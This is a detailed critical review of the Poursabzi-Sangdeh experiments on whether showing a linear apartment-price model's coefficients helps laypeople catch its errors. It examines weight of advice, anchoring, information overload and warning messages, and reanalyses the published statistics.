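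The true gap between the groups' average prices may also be larger than the gap between their average deviations. The CLEAR-2 group's average price was only $20,000 below the model's prediction, but individual deviations varied by nearly ten times that much. Unless almost everyone copied the model and a few people cut the price by a million dollars, some people must have gone above $1.5 million. Their answers increase the average deviation just as corrections of the model's mistake would.

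The evidence that the harm grows as apartments get more unusual is weak. In the second experiment, the gap in deviation was 0.15 standard deviations on apartment 11 and 0.34 on apartment 12, as the researchers had predicted, but they did not report a test comparing the two gaps. In the first experiment, the largest effect of visible coefficients was on prediction error for apartment 11, the less unusual of the two.

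It is also unclear whether showing people eight coefficients does more harm than showing them two. The effect of transparency did not differ significantly between the two-input and eight-input models in either experiment (p = 0.069 and p = 0.129). The researchers think information overload kept people from noticing the odd layout, yet the group whose estimates were closest to the model's wrong price saw only two coefficients.

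### Deviation as a sign of noticing

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that a person has detected and corrected a mistake if her own price is more accurate than the model's. They add that this doesn't mean she understood why the model went wrong. They have no selling price for apartment 12, so there they infer detection from a large gap between the person's price and the model's.

This inference can fail in several ways. A participant might notice that three bathrooms is absurd but leave the price alone because she assumes the model prices apartments better than she does. Another might have seen a bathroom valued at $350,000 so often that she accepts this mistaken figure and thinks the price is right. A third might never look at the number of bathrooms but still change the price by $150,000, as she did for every other apartment.

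The ordinary apartments help to rule out the possibility that the groups differed simply because black-box users were more inclined to change any price. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients deviated from the model's predictions by about $12,000 more than black-box users did on ordinary apartments, but by about $37,000 less on apartment 12. If a general inclination to change prices explained the difference, black-box users should have deviated more in both cases. The reversal suggests that they were reacting to something about apartment 12, though it doesn't show what.

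People's confidence ratings for the model's predictions offer a more direct measure of whether they noticed a problem. Someone who noticed one with apartment 12 could have given the model's price a low rating, even if she then kept that price. The published confidence results concern the ordinary apartments, but the ratings for apartment 12 could help separate people who saw nothing wrong from people who had doubts but didn't act on them.

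Since then, researchers have developed finer ways to judge whether people rely on a model when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure this. About half looked only at whether people's final decisions followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Raees and Papangelis object that final decisions do not show whether a person noticed the error, because someone who reached the right answer may have recognized the advice as bad or may have ignored it and kept her original view.

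The usual remedy is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice. In the first two apartment experiments, people guessed what the model would predict but did not give their own price before seeing its prediction. A person who ended at $1.5 million on apartment 12 may therefore have given up a better estimate or never had one.

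This weakens claims about individuals more than the comparison between groups. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups should have started with similar ideas about what apartments cost, and any later difference between them must come from the displays. But the displays could have changed either how people used the prediction or what they believed about bathrooms, and we can't tell which from deviation alone.

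Prices raise another difficulty, because most of the newer measures assume a choice between accepting and rejecting. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a study of car listings with a two-way decision, in which every response falls into one of four classes:

- following correct advice,
- overriding wrong advice,
- following wrong advice, or
- overriding correct advice.

Someone who lowers the model's estimate for apartment 12 from $1.5 million to $1.4 million fits none of these neatly. She has corrected the model in the right direction but still accepted most of its mistake. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), only one of the common measures it lists works for numerical estimates. That measure is weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.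 Calculating it requires a first estimate.

The same paper says a study of appropriate reliance has to examine how people respond to both helpful and unhelpful advice. The apartment experiments did this by including both ordinary and unusual apartments.

### Objections to the two test cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe their experiments as using several representative apartments, which is fair for the ten ordinary ones, chosen to match the model's usual errors. But the finding about mistakes depends on two apartments, and the finding about deviation effectively depends on one. Both apartments have the same kind of flaw, and the model overprices both. The experiments included no comparable apartment whose unusual layout made the model's price far too low.

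Adding participants does not solve this problem. With 998 people, we can be fairly sure how such people respond to apartment 12, but it is still only one apartment. The researchers showed everyone the same apartments because a random selection would have added noise, making differences between the displays harder to detect. This is a sensible way to compare displays, but the results may not apply to the model's other mistakes.

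The researchers say they are confident that the model overprices the invented apartment, and this is hard to dispute because it has three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Apartment 11 provides a check with a real price, and people with the transparent model did worse there too. Still, some participants might have taken the invented apartment's three bathrooms for a typing error and priced an ordinary one-bathroom apartment instead. Their answers would count as excellent corrections of the model, even though they had noticed a fault in the listing rather than in the model's formula.

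Both apartments always came after the ordinary ones. The researchers chose this order because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake, so seeing apartment 12 early could have affected all the later answers. But by the end, participants may have been tired or settled into a routine. Every group had the same order, so the order alone cannot explain why the groups differed. It could have contributed if reading coefficients for 20 apartments was more tiring than looking at a black-box model, and the first two experiments do not rule that out.

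The flat pay also gave participants little reason to try hard. The researchers respond to doubts about online workers by citing studies in which workers with good reputations were about as attentive, honest and diligent as commercial survey panels and university participants. Low effort would make people in every group more likely to copy the model, so it doesn't obviously explain a difference between groups. But comparing a formula with an unusual apartment takes effort, and visible coefficients might help people who make that effort, as they might if their own money were at stake.

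The choice of laypeople limits the findings more seriously. The researchers justify it by noting that ordinary people are among those who use such models or live with their results, and they acknowledge that experts might respond differently. Unfamiliar Manhattan prices do not explain the effect on apartment 12, which was, if anything, larger in the second experiment. Most research on the subject also relies on laypeople. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, with about 309 participants on average, roughly a quarter of the number in the first apartment experiment.

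Finally, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not ask participants what they were thinking. They list this as a limitation and suggest interviews or having people think aloud as they work. A few dozen such sessions on apartment 12 might show whether people overlooked the bathrooms, saw them and trusted the formula, or checked the sum and felt reassured.

### How the researchers found the bathroom problem

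The researchers themselves used the visible coefficients to find cases on which the model would fail. The coefficients showed that an extra bathroom would raise the predicted price too much if nothing else about the apartment changed. Each bathroom adds $350,000, as much as 350 square feet of floor space. The three bathrooms in apartment 12 therefore add as much as 1,050 square feet would, which is more than the apartment's total area. To produce a large error, the researchers only had to find or invent a small home with too many bathrooms.

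The researchers note that such analysis would have been harder with a black box. How much harder depends on the model and on what people are allowed to do with it. If the researchers had been able to enter any apartment into a hidden linear model, they could have changed one bathroom to two and seen the predicted price rise by $350,000, which would have revealed the coefficient in a single trial. With a deep neural network, the effect of another bathroom might vary between apartments, and they would have needed many trials to find where it became absurd.

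Participants in the CLEAR groups saw the same figure of $350,000 per bathroom on their screens, but they had to judge the price of one apartment and were not looking for the formula's weak points. Nothing in their instructions prompted them to ask whether that figure made sense for a home of that size.

The researchers could also have programmed the screen, after reading the formula, to flag every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That rule would have flagged apartments 11 and 12, but it would need an exception for studios, which have a bathroom and no bedroom.

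## When people guess the price before seeing the model

In the first two experiments, people gave their own price with the model's prediction already on the screen, so their unaided guesses were unknown. For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people price every apartment before hearing of any model, and then let them revise. The researchers mainly wanted another measure of how closely people follow a model, because they were surprised that people had not followed the simple, transparent one more closely. In this experiment, people who saw the coefficients no longer stayed closer to the model's inflated prices for unusual apartments than people who did not.

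### Two prices for every apartment

The researchers returned to the original New York prices and recruited 1,000 new people on Mechanical Turk, paying each a flat $1.50. They excluded one person who reported technical difficulties. The other 999 were in five groups: CLEAR-2 (202), CLEAR-8 (200), BB-2 (202), BB-8 (198), and a group of 197 who saw the same screen as BB-8 with the label "Human Expert" in place of "Model." There was no separate group without advice, because everyone worked without advice in the first half.

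The opening instructions left out the model and the expert. People practiced on three apartments, pricing each one and then learning what it had sold for. They then priced the twelve test apartments from the earlier experiments, including the two unusual ones, in random order.

The researchers introduced the model or the expert only after people had priced the apartments themselves. People then went through the twelve apartments again, this time with the two unusual ones at the end. For each apartment, they saw their own first price and then the model's prediction before giving a final price.

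### Measuring how far people move

Weight of advice is a standard measure in research on how people take advice. Write u₁ for a person's first price, m for the model's prediction and u₂ for her final price. Then

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Suppose someone first guesses $800,000, sees the model predict $1,200,000, and settles on $1,000,000. She has moved $200,000 of the $400,000 between her guess and the model's prediction, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 1 if she had adopted the model's price and 0 if she had kept her own.

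Deviation cannot separate people who accept advice from people who already agreed with it. Imagine two people who both finish at $1,150,000 when the model predicts $1,200,000. Each has a deviation of $50,000. But if one began at $700,000 and the other began at $1,150,000 and never moved, their weights of advice are 0.9 and 0. When the final price lies between the first price and the prediction, the two measures are related by

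deviation = (1 − weight of advice) × |m − u₁|.

Deviation therefore depends both on how much a person gives way and on how far from the model she started.

If the first price equals the model's prediction, the weight is undefined because the formula's denominator is zero. The researchers left those cases out after checking that they were about equally common in every group. Near matches can also produce odd values. Someone who starts at $1,100,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and drops to $900,000 gets a weight of 2, although she moved away from the advice. Because the formula uses absolute distances, a person who goes from $800,000 down to $600,000 gets the same 0.5 as the person who went up to $1,000,000.

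A weight of 1 is not necessarily ideal either. If a person's errors and the model's errors are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate mixture gives the model a weight of

σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²),

where σₚ and σₘ are the typical sizes of the person's and the model's errors. In the first experiment, people without a model missed the prices of ordinary apartments by $331,000 on average, about twice the model's $165,000. With errors in that ratio, the best weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. It would be higher if people and the model tended to make the same mistakes, for instance because neither knew about an apartment's view. On an apartment that the model badly overprices, the best weight could be close to 0.

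### First guesses that already contained the model

In a small pilot, the researchers had people price an apartment, see the model's prediction, revise their price, and go on to the next apartment. They abandoned this simpler design because people in CLEAR-2 gave first prices that were closer to the model's predictions than other people's were (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001), although they had not yet seen the prediction for that apartment.

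However, participants had seen the formula on earlier apartments. In an earlier manuscript, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had learned the figures of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot and were using them to price the next apartment. The researchers call this a potential benefit of simple, transparent models. It probably is one for ordinary apartments, since someone who has learned a decent rule of thumb can price them better even without the model.

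Learning the model's formula can change a person's first guess, which distorts weight of advice. Suppose two people would both have said $800,000 if they had never met the model. One learns the formula and says $1,100,000, then sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,150,000. Her weight of advice is 0.5. The other uses a black box, says $800,000, sees the same prediction and moves to $1,100,000, for a weight of 0.75. The model raised the first person's price by $350,000 in total and the second person's by $300,000, yet the first person's weight is lower. Collecting all twelve first prices before anyone had heard of the model avoided this problem, because the groups then had no reason to guess differently.

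### Did transparency make people follow the model?

The researchers had predicted that people in CLEAR-2 would give the model more weight than people in BB-8 and deviate from it less. On the ten ordinary apartments, they found no significant difference in weight of advice (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205) or in deviation (t(798) = −0.87, p = 0.384). They concluded that the third experiment confirmed the first two.

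The averages for all the groups show a somewhat different pattern. The three values marked "about" were calculated from the published test statistics, and the rest are published averages.

| Group | Weight of advice | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | 0.64 | $123,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | 0.64 | about $125,000 |
| BB-2 | 0.55 | $142,000 |
| BB-8 | about 0.60 | about $130,000 |
| Human expert | 0.61 | $127,000 |

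Both transparent groups gave the model more weight than either black-box group did. The researchers' analysis of variance across all four groups with a model found a significant effect of transparency on weight of advice (F = 10.47, p = 0.0013). The average weight was 0.64 with visible coefficients and just under 0.58 without them, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 0.02 to 0.10. For someone whose first price was $300,000 away from the model's, a difference of 0.06 means moving $18,000 closer to the model's price.

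This does not contradict the comparison of CLEAR-2 with BB-8, which uses only half of the people and compares a transparent group with the black-box group that followed its model more closely. CLEAR-2 and BB-2 differ only in whether people could see the coefficients, and their weight of advice differs by 0.09, or about three standard errors. The researchers' variance tables show significant differences in weight of advice among the conditions, although their overview reports no significant differences in how closely people followed the model.

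There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers had registered a prediction about CLEAR-2 and BB-8, not about transparency in general. Their two analyses of following also contain six tests in total, though multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives about 0.008, which is still convincing. The effect of transparency on deviation was in the same direction but much less certain (F = 4.20, p = 0.041), and it would not be significant after the same correction.

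People who saw the coefficients gave final prices about $12,000 closer to the model's than people who did not, whereas in the first experiment those who saw them ended up about $12,000 further away. This $24,000 change is about three standard errors, so it is probably not just chance, and it suggests that the effect of seeing the coefficients depends on what else people are doing. Perhaps seeing the formula gives people who have already committed to a price a reason to change it. On ordinary apartments, moving further toward the model would have helped if the best weight on its prediction is 0.8 or more, because every group's average weight was well below that.

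### A model and a supposed human expert

Any adviser, human or computer, who gives only a number is a kind of black box, so the researchers wanted to know whether people would treat the same predictions differently if they thought a person had made them. Jennifer Logg and colleagues had previously found that people who know nothing about the quality of advice follow it more closely when they think it comes from a computer rather than a person.

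That preference did not appear here. The expert group and BB-8 did not differ significantly in deviation (t(994) = 0.45, p = 0.655) or weight of advice (t(1005) = −0.38, p = 0.704). Based on the published statistics, any true difference in weight of advice is probably smaller than about 0.07.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people stopped caring about the label as they gained experience with the advice over twelve apartments. But that experience taught them little about how accurate the advice was because, as the researchers describe the procedure, people learned actual selling prices only in training, before the model or expert appeared. They could see how far the advice was from their own guesses, but not which was closer to the actual price. Another possibility is that the label was too weak to convince people. A box with arrows running into it from eight facts looks like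 a computer program even if it is labeled "Human Expert," and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed the expert was real.

### The unusual apartments

For the two apartments with too many bathrooms, the researchers compared how far people's final prices were from the model's. Showing people the model's coefficients made no significant difference to this gap for apartment 11 (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.337) or apartment 12 (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847).

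Transparency had no significant effect on deviation for apartment 11 in any of the three experiments. In the first two, the harm for that apartment showed up in prediction error, but the researchers report only deviation for the third. So the evidence that the harm disappeared comes from apartment 12.

On apartment 12, the variance tables imply that the final guesses of people who saw the coefficients were only about $3,000 closer to the model's $1.5 million than those of people who didn't. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about $29,000 closer to $24,000 further away. The gap in the first experiment was about $37,000, which is outside that interval, but that estimate was uncertain too. Testing directly whether the gap shrank between the first and third experiments gives a p-value of about 0.06. Pooling the first two experiments and measuring the gaps in standard deviations lowers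 it to about 0.01. The gap probably shrank, but the third experiment's p-value of 0.847 makes the change look more certain than it is.

The gap could have closed because people who saw the coefficients became better at correcting the model, or because black-box users became worse. The earlier manuscript states that people in the transparent groups corrected the model's mistakes better than in the previous two experiments. The published version claims only that they did no worse than the black-box groups. If the aim is to catch errors, only an improvement in the transparent groups would be a reason to have people guess before seeing the model.

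The prices people guessed before seeing the model could also show whether those who accepted $1.5 million for apartment 12 had abandoned a better estimate of their own. The earlier experiments could not show this. The published tests for the unusual apartments use only final prices, but researchers could check this with the data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues released.

The number of inputs did matter for apartment 12 (F = 10.26, p = 0.0014). Both models predicted the same price, but the deviation differed by about $43,000 between people with a two-input model and people with an eight-input model, which is larger than the effect of transparency in the first experiment. An F value has no sign, so we can't tell from it which group corrected the model more. People with a two-input model could see that it left out the number of bedrooms, which might have made them more suspicious. This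 result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the number of inputs seemed to have no strong effect on correcting mistakes in their first three experiments.

### Too many changes at once

It is tempting to conclude that guessing first removed the penalty. But the researchers changed several things between the first experiment and the third.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
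| Own price before seeing the model | No | Yes, for all twelve apartments |
| Question about what the model will predict | Yes | No |
| Earlier number on screen during the final estimate | The person's guess at the model's prediction | The person's own first price |
| Training | Ten apartments, with the model's predictions | Three apartments, without a model |
| Times each test apartment appears | Once | Twice |
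| Confidence ratings | Yes | No |

Guessing first could have worked by making people look at the apartment. Someone who has to price a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, without a formula to read, may well notice the bathrooms and may then remember them when the apartment appears again with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues consider this likely because they attribute the earlier penalty to information overload.

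A different explanation is that people anchored on their guesses of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen while they set their own price in the first two experiments. Black-box users tended to guess too low for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout. People in CLEAR-2 could work out that it would not, so their guesses were higher and more accurate. If so, the people who understood the model best had the most misleading number in front of them when they set their own price. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first price instead, and random assignment should have made those prices similar across the groups.

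The penalty would disappear under either explanation, so its disappearance doesn't favor one over the other. The training may also have mattered, because it showed people some of the model's mistakes in the first experiment but not in the third. In the third experiment, all four groups with a model followed it more closely on ordinary apartments than any group had in the first, perhaps because they had never seen it fail.

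Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the two steps independently. Half the people could give their own price first, and within each half, some could guess the model's prediction while others skip that step. If giving their own price first helped even people who also had to guess the model's prediction, attention to the apartment would be the better explanation. Everyone in the third experiment followed the same new procedure, so their results can only be compared with those of different people in an earlier experiment.

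### Guessing first as a remedy

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that designers ask people for their own predictions before showing them the model's prediction, or even the model itself. They cite Kim, Reinecke and Hullman, who found in 2017 that people remember and understand data better if they first predict it and then get feedback. This support is indirect, because people in the third apartment experiment got no feedback on the twelve test apartments.

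The drawbacks of asking people to guess first are that they must estimate each price twice and may stick too closely to their first guess. Sticking to it will make their estimates worse on ordinary apartments, where the model is usually more accurate than they are. The third experiment gives no sign that this was a large problem, since people deviated less from the model than in the first, but the two experiments were run separately and with different training.

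A more serious difficulty is that nobody can use the third experiment's procedure at work, because an appraiser cannot price all her future apartments before she first hears of the model. She would price one, consult the model, and go on to the next. People did this in the abandoned pilot, and the guesses of those who had seen the simple formula soon began to resemble its predictions. An appraiser influenced in this way might add $350,000 for each bathroom in a three-bathroom apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Her first price would repeat the model's mistake, and the prediction would seem to confirm her judgment. The pilot's published result does not cover this case, so how often it would happen is unknown.

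Most of the studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for their own judgment before showing them the model's prediction. If this makes people examine the case more carefully, those studies could underestimate how often people miss a model's errors when they see its prediction straight away.

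## When people are warned that an apartment is unusual

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their fourth experiment to test whether the harm on apartment 12 came from information overload or from participants anchoring on their own guesses of the model's prediction. They no longer asked participants to guess the prediction, and they told half of them that the apartment's layout was unusual.

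### Overload and anchoring

The researchers use "information overload" to mean that a display has more items than people can visually attend to. Coefficients take up some of that attention, so a person may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The researchers distinguish this from overloading working memory, which would make it hard to keep numbers in mind while calculating. If overload is the explanation, black-box users corrected the model more because they had less to look at.

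Anchoring can affect even a person who has noticed everything. Suppose someone thinks apartment 12 is worth $900,000 and settles on the average of that figure and whatever prices are on her screen. In the first experiment, the screen showed her guess at the model's prediction as well as the prediction itself, $1.5 million. If she could see the formula, she would have guessed about $1.5 million, and her final price would be

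($900,000 + $1,500,000 + $1,500,000) / 3 = $1,300,000.

A black-box user who had guessed $1.2 million would give a final price of $1.2 million. In the third experiment, both users would have seen their own first price of $900,000 instead of the guess and given a final price of $1.1 million.

Overload should do the most harm with eight coefficients, whereas anchoring should do the most harm with two, because the CLEAR-2 group guessed the model's predictions most accurately. The CLEAR-2 group stayed closest to the model's price for apartment 12, which weakly favors anchoring. The researchers thought overload and anchoring might both contribute.

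An experiment can separate anchoring on guesses from overload if nobody guesses the model's prediction. If anchoring is the cause, the person in the example would then average her own $900,000 with the model's $1.5 million and end at $1.2 million whether or not she could see the coefficients, so there should be no gap between the displays. If overload is the cause, there should be a gap, and it should close if something else makes everyone look at the layout.

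### The fourth experiment

The researchers recruited 800 new people on Mechanical Turk and paid each a flat $1.00. Everyone used the two-input model. About half could see its coefficients, and the rest used it as a black box. In each of these conditions, about half the people saw a red message whenever an unusual apartment appeared: "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms." The researchers also asked them, in a second red line below the apartment, to take the unusual layout into consideration. Each of the four resulting groups had 195 to 202 people.

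To keep the experiment short, the researchers used only five of the original ten training apartments and five of the ordinary test apartments. They then added two unusual apartments, in random order, with an ordinary one-bedroom apartment between them. For each test apartment, people saw the model's prediction, rated their confidence in it, and estimated the price themselves.

One of the unusual apartments was apartment 12. The other was new and also invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The formula gives

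$350,000 × 3 + $1,000 × 350 − $260,000 = $1,140,000,

which rounds to $1.1 million. With a single bathroom, the same formula would give $440,000. During training, everyone had learned that a two-bedroom apartment of 1,150 square feet sold for $1.15 million, so the model was asking about the same price for less than a third of the space.

The researchers also changed how they measured correction. They subtracted the model's prediction from the person's price and kept the sign, which the earlier measure had ignored. An average well below zero means that people moved the price down, which is the right direction for both apartments. Neither apartment has a selling price, so nobody can say how far down people should have moved it.

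### What the message changed

| Comparison | Apartment 12 | 350-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Message compared with no message | more correction, t(791) = −4.72, p < 0.001 | more correction, t(795) = −5.00, p < 0.001 |
| Transparent compared with black box, no message | less correction, t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001 | less correction, t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001 |
| Transparent compared with black box, with message | no significant difference, t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 | no significant difference, t(394) = −1.64, p = 0.101 |

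People who saw the message lowered the prices of both apartments more than people who didn't. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less than black-box users did, as in the first two experiments. Three samples have now shown this result for apartment 12, and the researchers also found it for a second invented apartment.

Without the message, people's prices differed between the displays by about 0.37 standard deviations for apartment 12 and 0.35 for the smaller apartment. These figures are converted from t values in the same way as for the first two experiments. If the standard deviation of people's prices was about $196,000, the same as for their deviations in the first experiment, the gap for apartment 12 was roughly $70,000. That is a tenth of the model's error if the model was $700,000 too high.

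The warning lowered prices by about 0.33 standard deviations for apartment 12 and 0.35 for the smaller one, averaged over both displays. This effect was about as large as that of hiding the coefficients from people who got no warning.

### Did the gap close?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the gap between the displays disappeared when people saw the message, because they found a significant gap without the message and no significant gap with it. But two gaps of almost the same size could have p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, and only the first would be significant. Showing that the message closed the gap requires testing whether the gap was smaller with the message than without it, and the researchers report no such test.

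The published figures are enough for a rough comparison of the gaps. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.10 standard deviations, so the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14 standard deviations.

| In standard deviations | Apartment 12 | 350-square-foot apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without the message | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gap with the message | 0.00 | 0.16 |
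| Shrinkage | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Shrinkage divided by its standard error | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Approximate p-value | 0.01 | 0.18 |

This is fairly good evidence that the message narrowed the gap for apartment 12. For the smaller apartment, the shrinkage could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap that remained there runs from about −0.03 to 0.36 standard deviations. The top of that range is as large as the gap without any message, so "disappeared" is too strong a word.

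The calculation assumes that people's prices were about equally spread out with and without the message. The degrees of freedom in the published tests suggest that the two spreads differed by only about 10 percent, which would barely change the results. The average shrinkage over the two apartments is between 2.0 and 2.8 standard errors, depending on how closely each person's two prices were related. The message probably reduced the harm from visible coefficients, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Anyone can run the exact test on the data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues released.

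### What dropping the guess rules out

Nobody in this experiment guessed what the model would predict, so no such guess could pull up anyone's own price estimate. Yet without the message, people using the transparent model still corrected its mistakes less. This is strong evidence that anchoring on one's own guess isn't the whole reason for the harm, though it may have added to the harm in the first two experiments, where the guess was on the screen.

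In the third experiment, the gap on apartment 12 was close to zero. People did not guess the model's prediction in either the third or the fourth experiment, but the gap returned in the fourth, so leaving out the guess probably did not remove it. The remaining possible explanations are that people in the third experiment priced the apartments beforehand, that they saw their own first price while revising it, and that their training was different. Seeing their first price may have anchored them, which the fourth experiment did not test.

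People could still have anchored on the model's price after the question was dropped, although the researchers write that dropping it removed the potential for anchoring. The price was still on the screen, and people rated their confidence in it just before giving their own estimate. Both displays showed the same price, so anchoring can explain a gap between them only if visible coefficients strengthen the anchoring. That could happen if people take a number more seriously when they can see where it comes from.

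### Other reasons the message might have worked

The overload explanation does not easily account for the black-box groups' results. Rough estimates from the combined published tests suggest that the message lowered transparent-model users' prices by about 0.52 standard deviations for apartment 12 and 0.45 for the smaller apartment, compared with 0.15 and 0.26 for black-box users. The 0.15 drop could be chance, but the 0.26 drop is more than two and a half standard errors from zero. Black-box users had no coefficients to distract them, yet the message still seems to have helped. Either many of them had missed the layout for some other reason, or the message did more than direct attention.

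The warning may have given people permission to disagree with the model. A participant who saw three bathrooms in 350 square feet might have found the price absurd but assumed that the computer knew better. When the researchers asked her to take the layout into account, she had a reason to trust her own judgment, and perhaps a hint that they expected a different answer. The researchers did not tell participants that the price was too high, but people on average still moved it down, so they seem to have known which direction was right.

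The formula may also have made the price seem justified. In the instructions for the first experiment, which they adapted for the later ones, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told CLEAR-2 users that "Each bathroom is worth $350,000." Someone who notices the three bathrooms and believes this will value them at $1,050,000 and find that the total adds up. A warning that the combination is unusual gives her a reason to doubt that the formula applies, so the gap would narrow in this case too, even if she noticed nothing new.

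The third experiment counts somewhat against the idea that seeing the formula makes an absurd price look reasonable. Seeing the formula moved people's prices closer to the model's on ordinary apartments but hardly at all on apartment 12. This might be because people had already committed to a much lower price there.

"Overload" is also an odd name for what happened on the two-input screen, because the transparent version adds only two coefficients and a constant to a display that already contains eight facts and a prediction. One of those coefficients belongs to the number of bathrooms, so a person who reads the formula is looking at the input that went wrong. She can more easily miss the number of bedrooms, which the two-input model does not use. Perhaps the formula draws people's attention to the inputs it contains and away from the others. If so, a message naming both bedrooms and bathrooms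 would correct this directly.

The researchers left the eight-input model out of the experiment because the number of inputs had not seemed to affect correction strongly. That fits poorly with their overload explanation, since more coefficients should cause more overload. They also cite CLEAR-8's poor results on ordinary apartments as support. But on those apartments the CLEAR-8 group departed too far from the model's predictions, whereas the harm on apartment 12 came from following the model too closely. Overloaded people might make both errors, by pricing carelessly and overlooking odd layouts, but we can't tell from the explanation which error to expect in a given case.

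None of these experiments measured attention. Researchers could track people's eyes, or hide an apartment after people price it and ask how many bedrooms it had. If overload is the cause, people who saw the coefficients should remember less. If the formula made the price seem justified, they should remember the layout just as well and defend the price. Researchers could also show only the line that points out the layout, to separate the effect of noticing it from the effect of being asked to act. Putting the same red warning on an ordinary apartment would show how much people change a price just because they see a warning.

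### What coefficients could add

Everyone in the experiment saw the facts about each apartment and the model's prediction. What could the coefficients have added? Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, answer a general version of this question by imagining an ideal user. She knows how apartment facts, predictions and selling prices are related across the whole market, draws the right conclusion from whatever she sees, and makes the best possible decision.

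Write X for the facts about an apartment, Ŷ for the prediction and Z for an explanation computed from the two. If R is the ideal user's average score with the information in brackets, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The explanation Z adds nothing, because she could compute it herself and then use any strategy that relies on it. Coefficients are an especially simple case, since they are the same for every apartment. If X includes all the model's inputs, as it did here, the prediction adds nothing either, so R(X, Ŷ) = R(X).

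Black-box users who suspected a linear formula could have worked out the hidden bathroom coefficient on paper from three of the training apartments. The model priced a 550-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $0.6 million, one of 1,150 square feet with one bathroom at $1.2 million, and one of 1,300 square feet with two bathrooms at $1.7 million. The two one-bathroom apartments differ by 600 square feet and $600,000, so each square foot adds $1,000. Subtracting the value of the floor area leaves $50,000 for the 1,150-square-foot apartment and $400,000 for the one with two bathrooms. The second bathroom therefore adds $350,000, which is exactly the hidden coefficient. Probably few users did this calculation, since they were paid a dollar.

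Extra information can't hurt an ideal user either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that she can always ignore it, while real people may misread it or give it too much or too little weight. Visible coefficients would therefore neither help nor harm her. If real people do better or worse with them, the reason must be how people use what they see. Guo and colleagues point out that expecting an explanation to help already assumes that people use the other information imperfectly.

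This argument has an important limit because it assumes a user who knows the market. The participants had seen five sales and mostly didn't know what homes cost on the Upper West Side. The figure of $1,000 per square foot was new to them, and the researchers had estimated it from sales the participants never saw. A newcomer can learn about typical prices from the coefficients, but they help much less with apartment 12, because the bathroom coefficient the newcomer would learn from is the one that causes the error.

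Guo and colleagues separate three easily confused quantities: how much an ideal user could gain from the information in a case, how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided, and how much people improve when they get the explanation. The apartment experiments measure the third. To see why this improvement varies so much, Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier studies in which people classified texts with a computer's help.

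In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, and even highlighting words at random raised it by 7. In the other task, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. People were poor at spotting fake reviews by themselves, so they had much to gain. For the product reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss.

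The first apartment experiment already included a group without a model, and these people named lower prices for both unusual apartments. Their ordinary sense of what a small home is worth could have corrected much of the model's error, but people who had a model lacked a reason to use that sense.

People do not always use the information on the screen. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) examined a task in which an AI's predictions captured about 65 percent of the value that an ideal user could get from the available information, while people's unaided decisions captured about 15 percent. When people saw the predictions, their decisions captured only about 30 percent, far less than if they had copied the AI.

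*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes explanations that draw attention to signals the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions do not. This would suit ordinary apartments, where people should follow the model more. They should follow it less for unusual apartments, because the number of bedrooms matters there and the two-input model does not use it. The red message pointed people to something the model leaves out, which its coefficients could not show them.

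### Automatic warnings and hidden formulas

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two ideas for future tests. Designers could train a second model to detect cases that may be outliers, meaning unlike most of the data, and warn people about them. They could also hide a model's workings until the user asks to see them.

An automatic warning would be harder to get right than the one in the experiment. The researchers wrote their message by hand, named the two inputs that clashed, and showed it only for apartments that the model badly overpriced. A detector will also flag unusual apartments that the model prices well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 apartments have layouts that lead to large errors, and a detector catches 16 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 980. About one in four of its 65 warnings will be useful. People might learn to ignore the warnings, or might change good predictions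 because of them. The experiment included no false alarms, so we can't estimate from it how often either would happen.

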